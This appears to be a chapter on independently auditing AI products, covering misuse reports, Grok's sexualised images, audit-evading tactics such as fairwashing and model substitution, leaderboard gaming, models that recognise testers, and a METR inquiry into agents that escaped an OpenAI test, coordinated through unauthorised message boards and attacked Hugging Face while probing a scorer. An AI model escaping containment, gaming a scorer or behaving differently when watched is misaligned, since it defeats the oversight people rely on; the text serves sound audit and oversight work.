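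Completing an experiment takes much more than a written plan, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found when they tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. All the participants had internet access, and the researchers randomly chose 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was one that laboratories use to carry genes.

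Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. On average, people with AI got further through the steps. More of them also succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For another task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

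So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The 95% confidence interval includes anything from AI users being a quarter as likely to finish as people without AI to being 2.6 times as likely. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

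The safety filters were off, so they cannot explain the small effect. But the trial tested only novices working alone with mid-2025 models after four hours of training in how to use them, so it provides no evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models released since. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real wrongdoer would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

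The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. The researchers guarded against this by registering their main measure in advance and judging the samples without knowing who had used AI.

A much smaller experiment would be enough for the screening tool. The auditor could give 20 recruiters the same 500 invented CVs, some with hints of union activity, and let half the recruiters use the tool. Any recruiter can spot a shop steward in a single CV, so the experiment would measure how much the tool helps recruiters find all such applicants in an hour.

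### What companies report about misuse

Companies can see misuse that leaves no public trace. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark". Its operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

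Outsiders had already noticed some of the campaigns' output. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a false video about Ecuador that fact-checkers examined in March and a fake recording about La Paz's water supply that Bolivia's government denied. But nobody had publicly attributed these efforts to Russia, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI could make the link because the operators had also used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses. The reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which suggested that the group controlled the think tank.

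A search for AI-written text would have missed much of this campaign, because local employees who apparently knew nothing about the Russian connection wrote most of the think tank's material. OpenAI also had only a partial view, because it can observe only what people do with its own products. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that operators may use different AI models for different parts of their work.

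OpenAI also controls what readers can check. It counted almost 100 articles by the Iranian campaign's seven fake journalists in about a dozen outlets but did not name the outlets, so readers cannot check with the editors. It rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on its own six-point impact scale; most earlier campaigns had scored 1 or 2. The fact-checks and official denials give some independent support for the Russian rating.

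The misuse reports that AI companies publish contain selected cases, so readers cannot work out how common misuse is or whether it is rising. A company has more reason to publish a case in which it caught foreign propagandists than one in which a large, paying customer used its product to find union organisers. An auditor could ask the company for a list of all confirmed cases in a period and compare it with the published ones.

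### Counting Grok's images from outside

Outsiders can count misuse when a product's output is public. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress real women and children or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. A safety test in early December could not have measured this surge because it had not yet begun.

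Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised or showed people in little clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives another estimate.

| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
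| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. Images of these women made up about 43% of the total, close to the figure from Conger and colleagues, although the two groups used different definitions.

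All three relied on AI models to sort the images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to an estimate of about 23,000 among 4.6 million images. With sampling error alone, the total could be roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the software's mistakes about people's ages could widen that range.

Others soon repeated the estimates without these limits. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public database of incidents, describes all 3 million images in CCDH's wider estimate as non-consensual. But CCDH's count included images of people in underwear or swimwear, and nobody can tell from a picture whether its subject agreed. Musk, for example,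 posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, which would fit CCDH's definition. This doesn't cast doubt on the scale of the abuse, but an auditor who quotes such a figure should check the original count.

The counts also cover only what is public. X restricted image-making by Grok's account on 8 January and again the following week, but Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. A fall in the public count could therefore be partly due to users moving there. Outside researchers may also meet resistance. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

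EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three official risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the assessments because it is part of X's service or closely connected to it. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

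Outsiders could not count how often the CV-screening tool is misused, because managers' requests and the tool's answers never appear in public. Any evidence of misuse has to come from the vendor's or the retailer's logs.

### Checking usage without reading every conversation

A company can summarise its logs instead of opening them to an auditor. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. A model summarises each conversation, omitting identifying details, and software groups similar summaries together. To protect privacy, the system leaves out groups that come from too few users. The vendor could learn from such a summary that 2% of requests concern applicants' private lives, but it might learn nothing about the one manager who asked about unions.

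The auditor also needs a way to check the summary. She could have the vendor freeze its list of logged requests, then pick 500 at random herself and read them. If the 2% figure is right, she should find about 10 requests of that kind, usually between 4 and 16. If she finds 30, the summary is wrong.

Testing for misuse by customers means reading some real conversations, which raises a serious privacy objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the screening tool's logs contain applicants' CVs. Users who expect strangers to read their words may stop asking for help they need. An auditor's notes can leak, and a government could demand them.

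Supporters of access can reply that these conversations are already not fully private, since OpenAI could describe the Russian group's wage scales only because it had examined the group's use of ChatGPT. On this view, the question is whether someone independent should check the company's interpretation. The auditor could work on the company's computers with names removed. Removing names only partly answers the privacy objection, because a detailed conversation may still identify someone, and the rarest conversations are often the easiest to recognise. The case for access is stronger for a work tool than for a personal chatbot, since an employer can reasonably inspect what its managers ask on its behalf.

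An auditor can test a company's monitoring by making forbidden requests from test accounts, without reading anyone's conversations. One executive at the company would know about the test, but the monitoring team would not. Suppose the team catches 14 of 20 test accounts, a detection rate of 70%. If it also caught 35 real cases in the same period, the true number of real cases might be about 35/0.7 = 50. With only 20 test accounts, the detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, so the estimate ranges from about 40 to 77 cases. The estimate will be too low if real wrongdoers hide better than the auditor does, as they probably will.

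### Sharing incidents and flaws

Because wrongdoers use several products, companies could learn more by pooling their cases. A shared record could show that the same network writes its articles with one company's model and its social media comments with another's. Companies may hesitate to contribute, even if the law requires it, because the one that reports most candidly will appear to have the most misuse. The record should therefore state how hard each company looked for misuse. It should also link every entry to its evidence so that readers can catch errors like the one in the OECD's database.

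Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI system often have nowhere suitable to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard report forms, disclosure programmes at AI companies with safe harbours for people who report flaws, and a coordination centre that passes each report to everyone affected. The proposal borrows from software security, where such arrangements are common. The centre matters most when many products share one model. If a recruiter discovers that a screening tool will sort applicants by their likely politics, the vendor can fix its own product, but dozens of other vendors may have built on the same model and would never hear about the flaw without the centre.

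A common channel has its own risks, since a collection of unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to an attacker. The centre would have to restrict access to its files and give companies time to make repairs before it published anything. The channel also depends on companies' willingness to act. Grok's users posted the evidence in public, and women asked X to delete images of themselves, for days before X restricted the feature.

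## Checking that the tested product is the one in use

A test of the CV-screening tool helps the retailer only if the auditor tested the tool that its recruiters use. She may have tested something else without realising it. The vendor can connect her to a different model, give her false reasons for the tool's decisions, or change the tool during or after the audit. The model may also behave differently because it detects a test, even if nobody at the vendor intended that.

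The tested product can differ from the one in use by accident. For example, a vendor may set up a separate copy for the auditor to protect customers' data and forget to copy last month's settings. Volkswagen, however, deliberately installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

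### Answers that the vendor controls

Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 CVs through a test account that the vendor gave her, and the tool selects men and women at equal rates. The tool may do this for everyone or only for her account. She cannot find out which by sending more queries through that account, because the answers would be the same in both cases. She needs information that the vendor does not control. Access to the model's internal calculations can help, as Goyal and colleagues found with swapped answers, but the vendor in this case cannot provide it.

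The auditor can instead use what she already knows about the task. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses how well this works. Suppose she has a set of CVs that experienced recruiters have already judged, and she expects an honest tool to agree with them most of the time. Call the set of systems that meet this expectation *H* and the set of fair systems *F*. A vendor that knows *H* can give her the answers that a system in both sets would give, and so appear honest and fair whatever its real tool does. The proof requires only that at least one system belongs to both sets. If none did, the auditor would know before she started that no honest system could pass.

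A public test set with published answers therefore gives no protection against a company that wants to cheat, though a secret set gives some. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models on US census records and photographs of celebrities, then altered the models' answers to hide differences between groups. Depending on the task, they could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. They then gave the auditor a limit on errors, based on the accuracy of the best models, and raised the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000. For one task, recognising whether a person in a photograph was smiling, the gap they could hide fell to zero. In the other three comparisons, they could still hide some of the gap.

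An auditor may also mistake altered answers for the ordinary errors of an unaltered model. Suppose she tests 500 men and 500 women, and the tool selects 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The vendor could close the gap by reporting 50 extra women as selected, which changes 5% of the 1,000 answers. If the real tool disagrees with the recruiters on 15% of CVs, the altered answers will disagree with them on at most 20%. An auditor who accepts 20% disagreement will not detect the change. She could set a much lower limit for a tool that recognises smiles, because that task is easier than judging CVs, on which good recruiters disagree with one another.

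The choice of secret cases also matters. If the recruiters' own judgements show no gap between men and women, the method cannot catch the manipulation, because closing the gap moves the tool's answers towards the expected ones.

This is a worst case, in which the company receives all the queries at once and can recognise each of them. An auditor can make her CVs much harder to recognise by mixing them with ordinary applications. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also describe an ideal case, in which the auditor already has answers that the company gave without an audit in mind. They consider this unrealistic, and it may be for a regulator investigating a social network, but the retailer has months of scores in its own database.

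### Explanations that hide the real reason

Companies sometimes explain their system instead of giving access to it. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced that term for creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values, and showed that an explanation can do this. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the group whose decisions they wanted to explain, its predictions favoured men by 13 percentage points. They searched for a short list of if-then rules that imitated the model but looked fairer. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8% of decisions and had a gap of 5.8 points.

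Anyone who read the list would have thought the model was less than half as biased as it was. A second experiment, on records of criminal defendants in Florida, worked less well. The best list cut the gap from 17 points to 8 but matched only 74.8% of decisions. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found that such explanations also work on new cases and can be transferred to other models. They concluded that these explanations would be difficult to detect in practice.

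An auditor who has the real decisions as well as the explanation can list the cases where the two differ and count them by group. The rule list used to explain the census model disagreed with the model on 9.2% of decisions. The list showed a smaller gap between men's and women's results than the model did, so those disagreements must on balance have improved women's results relative to men's. The auditor can also calculate the gap from the decisions and ignore the explanation. Neither check works if the decisions she is given come from a special version for auditors.

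A single applicant can do neither. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and who were in parts of the data where the model was biased. For each woman, they found rules that gave the same decision and showed no bias among similar people.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that a single explanation can never reveal that a company is lying about its reasons for a decision. They compare the company to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. A hiring tool might similarly reject a woman because of her sex but give her lack of retail experience as the reason. She does lack that experience, so she can't detect the lie from her own case. It becomes visible only when her result is compared with that of a man who has the same CV and gets an interview.

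Finding such a pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 bank customers and swapped personal details between customers. Swapping employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign nationality together changed 4.25% of the decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They estimate that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding one. At those average rates, the formula for a clean run of tests gives lower figures, about 106 and 1,700. A rejected applicant could not run nearly that many tests, but an auditor easily could, and may already be running the matched CVs described under bias testing. The auditor should save any explanations that come with the scores, since the same pairs will test both.

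### The best of 27 private versions

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes give each model a score, and developers advertise a high rank. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place. Malik pointed out in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI* (2025) that the ranked version was an experimental one, optimised by Meta for conversation and unavailable to the public. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard version ranked 32nd on 12 April. It also notes that the differences in score between models are often marginal.

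*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) notes that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name and that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. The site's operators said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised.

A company can also get a flattering result by testing many versions and publishing only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on its leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

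To see how much luck matters, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. The operators, now called Arena, replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the error ranges, about 20 points either way, overlap. They are right, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes only its best score. The highest of 27 results from a bell curve is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. With errors of this size, a developer who submitted 27 identical copies could expect the best to score about 20 points too high.

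The two sides disagree about how large the gain is in practice. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that they chose the spread of scores in their simulations arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as visitors cast new votes. It also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair point about versions that really are better, because their advantage, unlike a lucky score, lasts as new votes come in. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address unpublished scores. The paper discloses that several of its lead authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

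Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, and they suggest a cap of three private versions at a time. Arena planned a milder change. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

The vendor could run 10 versions of its scoring scheme through the auditor's test and submit the one with the best impact ratio. The auditor can prevent this by recording the version before the first test, reporting how many versions the vendor tried, and repeating the final measurement with CVs not previously used with any of the versions.

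### Substituted models behind paid interfaces

Even an honest vendor may be wrong about which model it uses. It sends each CV to a company that runs the model, sometimes a reseller, and gets back only text. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes resellers whose answers did not match the model they advertised. One sold what it called GPT-5 at the official price, but the answers matched GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that such swaps also invalidate any benchmark run through the interface.

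A provider that replaces every answer is easier to catch than one that sends only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers complicate the search because they run the same model with different settings, which also changes the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for this problem:

1. The auditor runs her own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer from the service would be if that model had written it.
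2. She adjusts one setting, the temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, until the answers as a whole look typical. This removes most of the effect of honest differences in settings.
3. She counts the answers that still look very unusual and compares the count with what the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The researchers tried this on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. When they replaced 10% of the answers with answers from other models, the test raised the alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations, using 200 requests. It was weakest when the substitute was a closely related model. It never detected a 10% share of answers from the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary settings, even with 400 requests.

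One such audit costs less than $0.16 in fees, so the auditor can afford to repeat it and should do so before accusing anyone. But the audit requires the weights of the advertised model, so it doesn't work for closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. For those, she has to ask the vendor for its invoices and the model name in its request logs, and trust that the AI company serves the model it bills for.

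### Changes during and after a study

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect changes in a model served through an API. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages over many requests. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

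A research team monitored 189 services from 10 providers for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or under one per service per year. Nobody has confirmed these changes. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two said they could not share details. One of those two, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The team found no changes in the 19 OpenAI services it monitored.

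In New York, a bias audit of a hiring tool is valid for a year. At the rate of change Chauvin and colleagues observed, the AI services behind many tools would change within that year. Some of these changes will be new hardware or software that has no effect on who gets an interview, and the team's detection method cannot distinguish them from a new model. A detected change is a reason to rerun the bias tests. The method also works only on services that return probabilities, which 23% of the services the team could reach did.

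Even a company's leaders may not know that its product has changed. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which somebody altered the standing instructions for Grok on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

Some researchers have tried to design audits whose results stay valid when the company later changes its model. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) calls an estimate manipulation-proof if it stays accurate to within a chosen margin for every model the company might switch to that gives the same answers to the audit's questions. The auditor must know what type of model the company could use. If it is a simple scoring formula, the results for a few well-chosen CVs may be enough to work out the results for all the others. Language models are so flexible that two versions could give the same results on thousands of test CVs and different results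 on the next thousand.

Changes to a live product can also spoil academic studies of it. Around the 2020 US election, independent scientists worked with Meta to study whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm increased political polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed the feed during the study. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite the dispute as a case of an algorithm behaving differently before and during an audit. The objection leaves the scientists' comparisons intact for the months they studied, but it weakens any conclusion about the feed at other times. Outside researchers should ask the company for a dated list of changes covering the whole study and some months before and after it.

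### Models that recognise the tester

A model can make a test unreliable without the company's involvement, as the experiment with o3's reasoning suggested. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported that models respond to who seems to be asking as well as to signs of a test.

In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the name, email address and occupation of each of 280 users. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented colleagues of those people, a quarter were celebrities from other fields, and the rest were ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with the user. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, or respond to a request that might be harmful.

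The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. It graded 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale and refused requests about as often as it did for ordinary users.

A few people had a much larger effect. Claude's confidence in its predicted behaviour fell by 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. That is nearly eight standard deviations from the results for ordinary users, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from Emily Bender, a linguist known for her criticism of AI. In tests of 24 models from six families with Askell's name, reported confidence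 fell in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed this. The user's identity came up in Claude's reasoning in 0.84% of the trials that the team checked, and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. Mentions of the user were more common in some older models, and appeared in 64% of GLM-4.6's reasoning, but they appeared in less than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models.

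The study mostly measured what models reported about themselves, which may differ from what they do. Zhong and colleagues did not find the behaviour obviously harmful, but it gives an auditor a reason not to work from an email address at a famous testing organisation. She can run part of the test under her own name and part through an ordinary recruiter's account, and compare the results. The comparison will not reveal a model that recognises the CVs themselves as artificial.

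### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling real use | How the product treats actual users | Rare failures, and those that have not happened yet | Logs, and protection for the people in them |
| Version fingerprints | A swapped or altered model | Whether the change matters; close relatives of the model | The model's weights or its probabilities |
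| Cryptographic proof | Whether a particular model produced an answer | Whether that model is fair or safe | The provider's cooperation and a lot of computing |
| Unannounced retests | A product that the company tidied up for the audit | A model that recognises the test | A contractual or legal right to return |

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors must find a way to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies in the same article that sampling random interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems. They are describing different tasks, checking how a model behaves in use and anticipating new problems. A sample of last month's applications can show that a CV-screening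 tool marks down mothers, but it cannot show how the tool would treat a kind of CV that nobody has sent yet. The auditor has to invent such a CV, and the model may then detect that it is a test.

Cryptographic proof would be the strongest evidence that the tested model is the one in use. The provider would publish a code derived from the model's weights and attach to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it, without revealing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues note that the proofs take several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A lighter method needs much less computation but still depends on the provider's cooperation. Buyers can't count on such proofs until a large provider offers them.

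Unannounced retests are the most practical remedy for a hiring tool. The Gujarat reforms included them, but nobody has run a similar experiment with AI. Regulators would need to change current practice, which requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues.

The retailer can arrange a retest without asking anyone. Before the vendor hears about the audit, the retailer's recruiters submit 200 invented CVs as ordinary applications and save the decisions. They submit them again a day later to see how much the tool varies on its own. Suppose six decisions change. The auditor then submits the same 200 CVs through the account the vendor set up for her. If about six decisions differ again, she has probably been given the same tool as the recruiters. If 20 differ, chance is an unlikely explanation, and she should ask the vendor what is different about her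 account before she tests anything else. Repeating the test every month through a recruiter's account would also show when the tool has changed enough to need a new audit.

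## Learning what insiders know

The retailer can learn from a monthly retest that the screening tool has changed, but not that an engineer at the vendor argued against the change and lost. Staff know many things about a product that never show up in its output, an imbalance between them and outsiders that economists call information asymmetry. The auditor has to learn these things from people and records, because she would not know which test to run.

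### What staff know and where they write it down

Suppose an engineer once tried a scoring scheme that ignored career gaps. It raised the women's impact ratio from 0.74 to 0.88, but a large customer disliked the new rankings, so the vendor restored the old one. An auditor who tests the current tool will measure 0.74 and learn nothing about the abandoned version. Evidence of that version could decide a lawsuit, because a US employer can lose a disparate impact case by refusing to adopt an equally effective practice that causes a smaller gap.

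Most companies leave traces of such episodes somewhere:

| What staff may know | Records to ask for | Why the auditor may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The team tried a fairer version and dropped it | Experiment logs, history of changes to the code | The vendor hands over records for the released version only |
| A manager overruled a warning | Minutes of launch meetings, emails, internal chat | The minutes give the decision and leave out the argument |
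| A known fault remains in the product | Bug tracker, list of postponed repairs | Someone filed it under a harmless title |
| Customers have complained of harm | Support tickets, refunds, letters from lawyers | The sales team keeps them, and the auditor asked the engineers |

An auditor needs to talk to staff as well as read files, because staff can tell her which records matter. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that having a million documents helps an auditor no more than having none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. An auditor could usefully ask an engineer what he would test if he had her job and another month.

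### True answers that mislead

The auditor asks whether the vendor has tested its tool for sex bias. The compliance manager replies that it has, and that the latest test gave an impact ratio of 0.91. This is true, but that test covered office jobs, and four earlier tests on warehouse jobs gave ratios below 0.8. The manager may not be hiding the earlier results, because the engineers may never have told him about them.

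Facebook used a system called cross-check to give prominent users' posts extra review before removing them. When its Oversight Board recommended publishing the system's error rates in 2021, Facebook replied that it used cross-check for only a small number of decisions. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported, from internal documents, that the system had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook told the board that the number of decisions seemed small to teams making millions a day, but conceded that its wording could mislead.

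An auditor can protect herself by asking for a complete list before she asks for any results. Suppose the vendor has run 12 bias tests and four went badly. If the vendor chooses three to show her, it can choose three good ones. If she picks three at random from the full list, the chance that she misses all the bad ones is

(8/12) × (7/11) × (6/10) ≈ 0.25

With 12 tests she should read them all, but the same approach works for a list of 2,000 bug reports. She should also have a director sign a statement that the list is complete. Any convenient omission would then make the statement false, which is much riskier for the vendor.

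### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of that investigation in unusual detail.

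Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They and the company had agreed on seven questions: which models took part in the incident, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI had requested the last one. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked.

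The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had shut it down and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

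About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Hugging Face could examine the intrusion, but OpenAI held most of the messages and all of the recorded reasoning.

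The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way will contain too many attackers and too few agents that stayed out. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts (some duplicates) from a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board.

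They then checked the new set by choosing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The auditor of the screening tool can do the same by picking 100 applicants at random from the retailer's database and asking the vendor for its log entry on each. If six entries are missing, the logs are incomplete, even if the vendor believes they are complete.

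METR discloses weaknesses in the report's evidence. OpenAI limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had over 100. METR states that no unexplained redaction mattered to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They also say they worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their findings.

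According to a footnote, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. This does not prove that anyone at OpenAI had noticed the pattern by May, since staff may have worked it out afterwards. Investigators looking for warning signs would have had to ask whether anyone noticed at the time, but the agreed questions did not cover wider patterns.

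METR itself wanted a deeper investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry, which would trace the behaviour back to its causes in training, could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has after a crash. The comparison is fair, because airlines cannot negotiate the NTSB's questions, whereas METR would have had no access if it had rejected OpenAI's terms.

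### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who arrives after an accident has to reconstruct what employees saw at the time. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed permanently stationing evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. The same month, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

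Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model by its own staff. Apollo was seeking work as an embedded evaluator, but its argument is sound, because tests of a finished model cannot show whether the staff responsible for monitoring it ignored an alarm.

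The two companies have since made different arrangements. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

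Restrictions on conversations are the biggest limit on what embedding can achieve. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees not on a pre-approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the partners seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

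Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this condition in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, though he welcomes it as a voluntary step. There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, because one employee can be mistaken, but the requirement gives the company a say over the knowledge that embedding is supposed to provide. An engineer whose manager had overruled her warning would be unlikely to approach an assessor who might have to take her account to the company for confirmation.

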